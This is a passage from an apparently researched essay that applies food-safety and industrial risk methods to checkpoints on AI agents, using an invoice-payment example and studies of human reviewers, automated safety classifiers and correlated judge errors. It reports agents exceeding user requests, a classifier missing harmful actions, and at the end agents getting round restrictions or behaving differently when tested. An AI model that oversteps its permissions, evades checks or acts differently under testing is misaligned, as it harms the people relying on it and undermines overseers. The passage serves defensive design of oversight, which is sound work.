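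The same check would look excellent in a typical test. If half the test cases were harmful, 98% of its flags would be right, but only because harmful cases are 500 times as common in the test. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system for screening agents' work, makes the related point that the share of faulty work has to be estimated from records of ordinary runs. In a test set with planted errors, the designers choose that share.

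Suppose the company moves the limit so that it flags only 0.1% of harmless actions but catches 70% of harmful ones. The reviewer now gets about 17 flags, of which seven are real, but three in ten harmful actions go through. A beef plant has an easier choice, because it can heat the patties a little more than necessary and lose only some juiciness. With a score, catching more harmful actions usually means flagging more harmless ones, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

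Another option is to use a cheap score as a screen and send only the flagged actions to an expensive reviewer. *Jev-LiteMAS* gives the condition for this to save money:

cost of a screen < (1 − share escalated) × cost of a full review

In the first example, the screen escalates 2.1% of actions, so it saves money if it costs less than 97.9% of what a full review costs. With a five-cent screen and a $2 review, checking 10,000 actions would cost about $920 instead of $20,000. But the reviewer never sees harmful actions that the screen passes, so the two stages together cannot catch more than 95% of harmful actions, however good the reviewer is.

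### How many trials it takes to validate a limit

A beef plant can rely partly on published research. No comparable research exists for a company's own email classifier, so each company has to measure how often its check fails.

Suppose the company tries the check on n harmful test actions, and it catches every one. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

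p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials with no misses, or 2,995 by Lonkar's exact formula. One miss in n trials raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, so with one miss in 3,000 trials, the company can show only a rate below about one in 630.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and Lonkar warns that invoices from the same supplier template are not. If 3,000 test invoices come from 60 suppliers and an error depends entirely on the layout, the company has effectively tested only 60 cases. The upper bound is then about 5% instead of 0.1%.

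Testing several limits at once also takes more trials. A company that wants 95% confidence in five critical fields together can require 99% confidence in each, which takes about 4,600 clean invoices instead of 3,000. It can use the same invoices to test all five fields.

A bigger problem is finding the harmful cases. If one invoice in 1,000 is harmful, a company that gets 12,000 invoices a year gets 12 harmful ones. Collecting 3,000 would take 250 years, so the company has to write the test cases itself. The 3/n bound then applies only to those invented cases. A fraudulent email written by an employee for the test may be much easier to spot than one that a criminal sends from the supplier's own mailbox.

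Real conditions can also differ from test conditions. The test may contain clean documents while the agent receives crooked photographs of receipts, or a new supplier may write in another language. Lonkar therefore recommends using public document collections to check parts of a system, and a company's own documents to estimate how the system will perform in use.

The check itself can also get worse. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a test tool whose reliability sometimes drops without anyone seeing it directly. For example, a tool that has loaded an old copy of the code may keep reporting that every test passed. The original validation was sound, but it applied only to the tool in working order.

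Companies can also weaken the evidence for a limit by choosing it after they see the results. If a company tries 20 settings on the same test cases and keeps the best, part of its apparent success will be luck. In Lonkar's procedure, the company chooses the setting using one set of documents and then tests it once on another. If no setting meets the target, the system doesn't qualify to work without review, and the company may not relax the target afterwards.

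Exact limits avoid most of this work. Showing that $103 is more than 1% above $100 doesn't require testing 3,000 payments. The statistics matter where a model or a person has to interpret something. This is a strong reason to use an exact limit wherever one covers the hazard.

### When a check pays for itself

A valid check may still cost more than it saves. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and L the loss from each one that gets through, the check pays when

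p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × s

Here c is the cost of checking one action, f is the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly stops, and s is the cost of each false stop. The table uses the error rates from the earlier example and assumed costs of $2 per check and $50 per false stop.

| Per action | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | 0.001 × 0.95 × $10,000 = $9.50 | 0.001 × 0.95 × $2,000 = $1.90 |
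| Cost of checking | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of false stops | 0.999 × 0.02 × $50 ≈ $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Net result | Gain of $6.50 | Loss of $1.10 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns but is worth having only in the first. The break-even point is a loss of about $3,160.

The $2 may be too low if it covers only the reviewer's pay. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts, adds the cost of keeping other tasks waiting during the review. If that delay costs $7 per check, the total rises to $10 and the check no longer saves money, even when the loss is $10,000. Each new checkpoint that uses the same reviewers therefore raises the cost of the existing ones.

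Lonkar's version of the rule allows for mistakes that remain after review. If q is the chance that the agent's work is correct and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, a review pays when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 0.2% of items wrong. If an error would cost $2,000, a company should review any item with a confidence score below 99.55%. If an error would cost $100, the limit is 94.8%. An item with a score of 97% should therefore go to a person in the first case but skip review in the second. A company that uses one limit for everything will review too much of its minor work or too little of its important work. These limits also assume that the score is a true probability, so that about 97 in 100 items with a score of 97% are correct.

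Anand and Singh apply the same reasoning to a choice between checks. A more expensive check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the extra loss it prevents. Suppose a 20-cent check catches 80% of harmful actions and a $2 check catches 95%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action causes a $10,000 loss, the $2 check prevents another $1.50 of loss per action but costs another $1.80. Ignoring false stops, the company should choose the 20-cent check.

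### Early and late inspection in factories

These rules show whether a check at a given place is worth its cost. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, have worked since the 1960s on where to put inspections along a production line. They usually aim to minimise the cost of inspection plus the penalties for undetected defects, as Kogan and Raz put it in *Optimal allocation of inspection effort over a finite planning horizon*.

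Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point of the possible plans. In the simplest case, this means inspecting either everything at a stage or nothing, because if the items are alike and inspecting one more saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the next. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for inspectors who make mistakes. They found that the best policy at each stage usually, but not always, still had one range of conditions in which to inspect and one in which not to.

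*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic trade-off in how often to inspect. A factory that inspects after every stage finds defects before it does more work on the defective parts, but the inspections may cost more than they save. If it inspects only at the end, it pays less for inspection but may have to repeat every later stage because of a defect from the first.

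An agent's work can have the same trade-off. Suppose a run has ten steps that cost 20 cents each in computing, and a check at the end catches every error before it does harm. A mistake at step 1 wastes the nine steps after it, or $1.80. An early check that catches this mistake saves an average of 18 cents a run if one run in ten has it, but less than four cents if one in 50 does. The check is worth adding only if it costs less than it saves. It saves work but doesn't add safety, because the final check already prevents the harm. HACCP's third question, about whether a later step will control the hazard, draws the same distinction.

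*When to Inspect!* (1996), a summary of rules by Tang and Tang, advises factories to inspect after steps that often produce defects, and before steps that are expensive, could be jammed by a defective part, would hide a defect, or would make a defect costly to fix. Two of these rules apply to the invoice agent. Updating the supplier record hides a false account number, because the number then looks like the company's own data. Releasing the payment makes a mistake costly to fix. Under these rules, checks belong before both steps, which are the same two identified using the HACCP decision tree.

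The mathematical models fit agents less well. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found that most assume a single line on which every product passes through the same stages. Many assume that inspectors never make mistakes, and few allow for several kinds of failure that occur at varying rates. An agent that chooses its own steps, with a fallible model inspecting it, breaks all of these assumptions.

### Where to verify an agent's steps

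Researchers have recently begun to optimise checks for agents directly. The most detailed study of placement is *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took more than 100 workflows, damaged one step at a time, and measured how much worse the final answer became. They changed the step's instructions, removed some of the information it received from earlier steps, or replaced its output with a faulty one. Errors in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Errors in middle steps mattered least, except in steps that combined results from several others.

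Ro and colleagues then placed checks in that order, starting with the last step. For the same budget, this gave more accurate answers than placing checks evenly or at random. A single check could multiply a step's cost by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29. More expensive checks were not always more accurate, and some made the answers worse.

However, this order would give poor protection if applied to the invoice agent. A company that followed it and could check only two steps would check the ledger entry, which comes after the money has left, and the reading of the email. It would skip the change to the supplier record because that is a middle step. The ranking measures damage to a final answer, and later steps can often repair an answer but cannot bring back a payment. The method could still be useful if a company planted a false account number or a wrong amount at each step in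 a test system and measured the money lost instead of the accuracy.

*Sherlock* also saves time by letting the workflow continue while a check runs and undoing the later steps if the check fails. This cut the time to a fully checked result by up to 49%. This approach suits drafts and calculations, but a company should not let its agent release a payment while the check on the account number is still running.

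Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a different answer because the goal is to find the step that caused a bad result. Evidence about an early step weakens as later steps build on it. In a process with 50 steps and 10,000 test results, the final result is informative about roughly the last 47 steps if each step weakens the evidence by 15%, and about all 50 if each weakens it by 10%. When every step weakens the evidence equally, the best plan is to space checks evenly, because the longest unchecked stretch determines the worst case. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing had 40–47% lower worst-case error than putting the checks early, late or at random.

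For the 50-step task with an irreversible action at step 40, even spacing would put a single check after step 25 and leave the next 14 steps unchecked. A check just before step 40 would protect better, but it would be less useful for finding which of the 39 earlier steps needs fixing. A company that wants safety and diagnosis may need both checks.

Even weak checks can help in very long chains if there are enough of them. Anand and Singh consider a chain in which each step introduces an error 10% of the time and passes on any error it receives. Without checks, 41% of the work is wrong after five steps and 93% after 25. If every step catches just 20% of the errors it receives, the share of wrong work levels off at about 36%, and if it catches 60%, at about 16%. Even perfect checks would leave 10% of the work wrong, because they apply only to what a step receives, not to the new errors it makes.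 The model is deliberately simple, and Anand and Singh tested it with simulations rather than working agents.

The evidence from real tasks is mixed. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without checks. When a verifier chose among five proposed actions at every step, the agent solved 76.0% and needed about 36 steps per task instead of 46, but the total cost rose to 2.32 times the original. Over 100 tasks, the checks would add the cost of 132 unchecked attempts and solve half a task more, so each extra solution would cost as much as 264 unchecked attempts. The half-point gain may also be chance.

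*Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into mathematical models, had a better result with a few light checks. It looks for errors in a model's structure before the more compute-intensive work of coding and debugging, and this reduced total computation. The two systems do different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the results agree with Tang and Tang's advice to inspect before expensive steps.

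*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what share of actions to review instead of which ones. If a is the share that the agent takes without review, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The term β represents errors that spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing otherwise, much like the 1964 result for factories. If errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example where the harm is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The formula treats all actions as alike, so it doesn't help a company decide which fifth to review. It is more useful as a warning that harmless-looking actions may deserve some checks when their errors spread.

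### The cost rule and HACCP's yes-or-no test

HACCP's decision tree has no question about what a control costs. In the example with the $2,000 loss, a team that followed the tree would spend $3 per action to prevent $1.90 of loss, unless it had already dismissed the hazard as too small. Cost still affects the team's judgements about what is significant and acceptable, but its effect is harder to see there.

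The cost rule works best for frequent, moderate losses that the company bears itself. If the harm falls on a patient or a job applicant, the company may leave most of it out of L. One loss of $10 million also counts the same in an average as 1,000 losses of $10,000, although the single loss might close the company. For such hazards, it is safer to set a tolerable level first, as in HACCP and LOPA, and then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

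The rule also depends on p, which companies often don't know. With a loss of $10,000, the check in the example pays for itself if at least one action in about 3,200 is harmful. Errors in p as large as the disagreements over the ammonia plant would make the cost rule almost useless, while HACCP requires only a rougher judgement that a hazard is reasonably likely.

When a company does have figures, the two approaches can agree. In the invoice plan, about four of 204 changes to bank details a year are fraudulent. If calling the supplier catches nine in ten of these frauds and each fraud costs $18,400, a call prevents about $325 of loss on average and costs about $8, for ten minutes of staff time at $50 an hour. The second confirmation can stop only the frauds that the call misses, but it still prevents about $33 of loss for the same $8.

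By contrast, an approver who sees only the corrupted record might stop one fraud in ten. Four of the 12,000 payments are fraudulent, so at that rate each approval prevents an average of about 61 cents of fraud and costs 83 cents in time. Approvals also catch some wrong amounts, but the release rule does that more cheaply. The cost rule favours the same checks as the decision tree because the detection rate depends heavily on the step. A company that assumed the approver would catch nine frauds in ten would conclude from the same formula that the approval was worth its cost.

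## How reliable the checkers are and whether they fail together

The LOPA estimate for the invoice agent assumed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for both the phone call and the release hold, and multiplied the two. Both the 0.1 values and the multiplication need evidence. People who oversee agents may miss far more than one bad action in ten, and two checks that tend to miss the same frauds give much less protection than the product suggests.

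### How often people stop a bad action

The largest measurement comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that traditionally asked its user for approval before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they can read and judge the proposal.

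Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. As a safeguard, these reviewers had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.86.

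The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer protecting a real project might check more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, people would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to reach a PFD of 0.1.

Many users switch the check off, which gives it a PFD of 1. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

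People did better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these oversteps. The rate depended heavily on the action, as 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages.

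In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the tests supplied with it. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%), with beginners succeeding in 17% and advanced programmers in 57%. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a single PFD for "human review" averages over large differences between reviewers and tasks.

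In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked properly. The time they spent on a task was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference must be time spent fixing it.

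Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People can show this bias even while actively working with the machine. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, people described long exchanges with an agent in which they checked only whether the result seemed to work. Some did this deliberately on unimportant tasks, which is sensible. Others noticed they had done it only afterwards, for instance when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

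None of these experiments involved a phone call to a supplier. The caller has one question to answer and gets the evidence from outside the company, so 0.1 may be realistic for that check. It looks optimistic for a person who approves payments on a screen all day.

### How scrutiny fades

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

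Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing and justified trust, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. But if the agents' code had improved, reviewers would also have had less to comment on, and approval would have risen only for agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so their study shows that scrutiny fell but not whether it fell too far. Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence of whether it did, because the catch rate dropped while the danger stayed the same.

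Engineers in other industries have long tried to quantify such effects. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources to check these multipliers and found 180 papers with usable data. The values below are upper limits.

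| Condition | Errors multiply by up to |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Working at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| One more person than the task needs | 1.2 |

A check that fails 1% of the time in good conditions could therefore fail 11% of the time when done in a hurry. If the company promises suppliers that it will process changes within the hour, it may make its phone check unreliable. The last row is based on only three studies, one of them about driving tests, but it gives reason to doubt that adding a reviewer always helps.

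The small multiplier for boredom is compatible with how badly Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests. Their miss rate rose from about 83% to 95%, a factor of 1.14. The factor is small because they were already missing most of the dangerous commands.

Sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model, not experiments on people, but Anthropic's rates give a similar result. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day. One company sends its reviewer the 40 riskiest actions, which include eight of the ten. At a catch rate of 17%, the reviewer stops 1.4 of them on average. Another company sends 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones. If its reviewer's catch rate is 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% after that, the reviewer stops 0.6 of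 them on average.

### How good the automated checkers are

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the permission requests with a classifier that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. Its PFD was therefore 0.11, very close to the value LOPA analysts usually give a human.

The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates for an earlier version.

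| Test | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real cases, but with only 52 of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

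*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, found a much worse result on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions across the test's 128 scenarios. One reason is that many of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them later in the project's version history.

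The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 17% reflects how well the classifier judges the actions it sees in a small set of real cases. The 81% also includes actions that bypass the classifier, and it comes from scenarios chosen to be difficult. A company that wants a PFD for its own plan should test the check on that plan's hazards, by every route the agent can take, rather than use either figure.

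The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic has since made changes that cut its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

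For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. This is good advice only if those reviews are slower and better informed than the click-through approvals Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's counts suggest that a company would gain little by having both a person and a classifier check every action. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If people were as likely to catch the classifier's misses as any other command, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

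### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Adding a second model has the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. Their main panel had ten judges: five freely available models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206, on a scale where 0 means no relation. For n judges, the amount of independent evidence is roughly

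n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

so unanimous agreement among the ten was worth about as much as agreement among three or four independent judges. Hossain and colleagues add that this measures statistical evidence and does not mean that four judges could replace the ten.

The best models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. If two independent judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so the second judge corrects only about four in ten of the first one's errors.

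Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In the main data set, top models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or underlying design, but it also found that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. A different supplier is probably worth having if it costs nothing extra, but a company should not treat the models as independent in a LOPA table on that basis.

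Mixing strong and weak models worked better, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. When a weak judge that is wrong 34% of the time is paired with a strong one that is wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges. Mixing did not help in a majority vote, where the three strong models alone were right 93.3% of the time and a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time. The weak model is more useful as a second judge that can flag a case for a person to review, though this produces more false alarms.

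Checkers of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions warned them against reading the criteria too literally, a known weakness of that decision model.

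One likely reason is that some cases are hard for every checker, so even separately designed checks may not fail independently. Suppose two checks have nothing in common, neither influences the other, and each misses about 10% of frauds. One fraud in ten is well made, and each check misses 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. Both checks then miss about 6.4% of all frauds, compared with the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

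All these studies concern judging text, and shared errors may be more or less common when models review an agent's tool calls. Until someone measures that, it is safer to assume that two good models will often miss the same thing.

### What shared failures do to the invoice plan

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, covers along with more elaborate ones. It assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures, β, comes from a cause that defeats both. If each safeguard has a PFD of p, then

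chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared failures and the second is the chance that both fail for separate reasons. For the phone call and the release hold, with p = 0.1 and 30% of failures shared, this gives

0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

instead of 0.01. The agent accepts four false requests a year, so expected losses rise from 0.04 to about 0.14 a year, or from one every 25 years to one every seven. The company's limit was 0.05.

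| Share of failures in common | Chance that both checks fail | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.21 |

The plan meets its target only if the two checks share no more than about 3% of their failures. That would be demanding even for machines. An international standard puts the shared fraction at 0.5–5% for programmable electronics and 1–10% for field equipment such as valves, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. Two employees in the same office who check the same request are unlikely to share a smaller fraction of their failures than two valves do.

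The 30% figure is an assumption, and evidence on people is limited. Nuclear engineers use a 1983 handbook method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which raises the chance of a second error after a first. If the second check normally fails 10% of the time, THERP raises that to 14.5% after the first check fails if dependence between the two is low, 23% if it is moderate and 55% if it is high. The 30% assumption falls between moderate and high. Even low dependence would bring the invoice plan to 0.058 losses a year, just over the limit.

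Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these levels and that engineers have used them unchanged for four decades. They estimated dependence from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator and found values between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. These values are probably too high as a general guide, because all eight pairs had at least one joint failure and each value comes from only one or two in at most 16 trials. Still, the results suggest that the handbook's 5% for low dependence may be too low.

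### Where the dependence comes from

Four arrangements are likely to make an agent's checks fail together:

- **The same model family.** If the agent and the classifier that screens its actions are versions of one model, a forged email that convinces the first may convince the second.
- **The same summary.** Two reviewers who both read the agent's account of what it did are relying on one source.
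- **The same reviewer.** An employee who has already accepted a story on the phone will seldom reject it an hour later. The invoice plan therefore requires a second employee for the release hold.
- **A visible first approval.** Someone who sees "confirmed by phone" on the screen may treat the second confirmation as a formality. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has built a newer model of human error around this kind of effect, in which the first failure changes the situation that the next person faces.

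The summary deserves particular suspicion because it can mislead by omission. If the invoice agent could not open a supplier's contract and did not report this, both reviewers might assume it had compared the new details with the contract.

Some shared causes of failure lie outside the company's procedures. A dishonest employee at the timber supplier might answer the office phone and also be the contact named in the contract. That person could confirm the false account to both callers, even if each caller was careful.

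### The reviewer who takes the blame

When a bad payment goes out, the log shows who approved it. The approver's name is the easiest fact to find, so an employer, insurer or court may treat that person as the cause. In the timber example, blaming the approver would be unfair because nothing on their screen revealed the fraud. It would also leave the faulty checkpoint in place for the next approver.

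Responsibility is often harder to trace to people other than the reviewer. Nannini and colleagues explain that the firms that supply the model, build the agent and use it may be three separate companies with different duties under EU law. The reviewer usually works for the last of these and may know the least about how the agent behaves. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published safety frameworks describe access controls and code reviews in detail, but don't name who owns the policies these controls enforce or who has the authority to pause a system. The companies may have assigned these roles internally, but an outsider looking for someone to hold responsible would find the reviewer first.

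Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for effective oversight. This should count against blaming a reviewer who had no real chance of catching the error. But Nannini and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, so it is unsettled how the principle applies to an approval screen.

Reviewers may not object either. In Yan's experiment, participants reported a high sense of control under every arrangement, including the one in which the most overreach got through.

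A company can test whether it is fair to blame a reviewer by showing the same case, on the same screen, to several other reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most of them approve it, the fault lies with the checkpoint. In Anthropic's test, 910 of 1,053 people approved the dangerous command, and a company would learn nothing by disciplining any one of them. To run this test later, the company has to log what the reviewer saw as well as what they decided.

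### Fewer and better-informed approvals

Yan tested whether asking reviewers for approval less often might reduce the effects of fatigue. Another 35 participants set a standing rule (always allow, ask first, or never allow) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Requests fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but these participants stopped only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% among those who were asked about every action.

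They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, against 40% in the other group. It isn't clear why, but setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone, so the groups may have differed from the start. People probably don't tire after only 18 requests, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who face hundreds. But it does show that a shorter queue doesn't automatically make people more careful.

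The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

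For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools show whether an action is reversible, separate what the agent is permitted to do from what the user intended, and not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only be fatigue. Layout also affects what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents that operate graphical interfaces, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and often missed actions as a result.

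These studies identify bad requests, but none measured how much improving them would raise the catch rate. The change is easy enough for the invoice company to make without that evidence. The caller's screen can show the old and new account numbers, the phone number on file, and the date that phone number was last changed.

### Evidence from the system instead of the agent

Some direct evidence supports keeping the agent's own words away from the checker. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its designers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. They also removed tool results, which may contain planted instructions. When they tried putting both back, the classifier did worse on the real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

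A version with even more removed, which saw only the tool calls, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up, a limitation Anthropic accepted. The invoice company faces less of a trade-off because its reviewers can get the facts from the supplier record, the purchase order and the signed contract. They can read the agent's explanation afterwards, if they need it at all.

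### Planted errors

The invoice plan already tests its callers with false change requests at unannounced times. Anthropic's test is a good model for such planted errors because it changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command had no effect.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for that. Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results halfway through, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

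The same tests can measure dependence. Yang and Park give a formula for it:

dependence = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of errors the first check missed, m is the number of those the second check also missed, and k is the second check's usual miss rate. Suppose the company plants 100 false requests and the callers miss ten. If the second employee misses four of those ten and normally misses one in ten, the dependence is (4 − 1) / 9, or about 33%.

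At one planted request a month, collecting 100 would take more than eight years. A quicker test is to send false requests straight to the second employees and show half of those employees a log entry saying that a colleague has already confirmed the change. If the employees who see the entry miss more false requests than the others, the company should hide it until they have made their own decision.

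### Exact rules beside judgement

Fatigue and persuasive emails don't affect an exact rule, but it can still fail if a person or model has to interpret the action before the rule applies. Yan built software in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories, so that a user can forbid a whole category. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The invoice plan avoids this problem because its rules compare amounts, dates and account numbers, which need no sorting.

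An exact rule is most valuable where it fails for different reasons from the people beside it. Suppose the company responds to the estimate of 0.14 losses a year by adding a third confirmation call. If the third caller is open to the same shared causes, the expected losses are

4 × (0.03 + 0.07³) ≈ 0.12 per year

which is hardly an improvement. Suppose instead that its bank can compare the supplier's name with the registered holder of the new account and refuse a mismatch. Some thieves will open an account under a similar name, so the company assumes that this check misses three frauds in ten. It is three times as likely to fail as a phone call, but a convincing voice on the phone doesn't affect it. If its failures are independent of the calls, expected losses fall to 0.14 × 0.3, or about 0.04 a year, which is back under the limit.

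## What changes when the hazard reacts to the check

*Salmonella* in a beef patty dies at the same rate whether or not the plant publishes its oven temperature and thermometer positions, so the fourth premise, that the hazard does not react to the check, holds for the patties. For an agent, it can fail in three ways. An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice, which security researchers call prompt injection. Even without an attacker, an agent that meets a restriction can look for another way to finish its task. An agent can also behave differently when it judges that it is being tested. These problems need separate treatment because a filter for planted instructions may not stop an agent that ignores a limit, and tests can miss both problems if the agent behaves differently during them.

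### Attackers look for the weakest point

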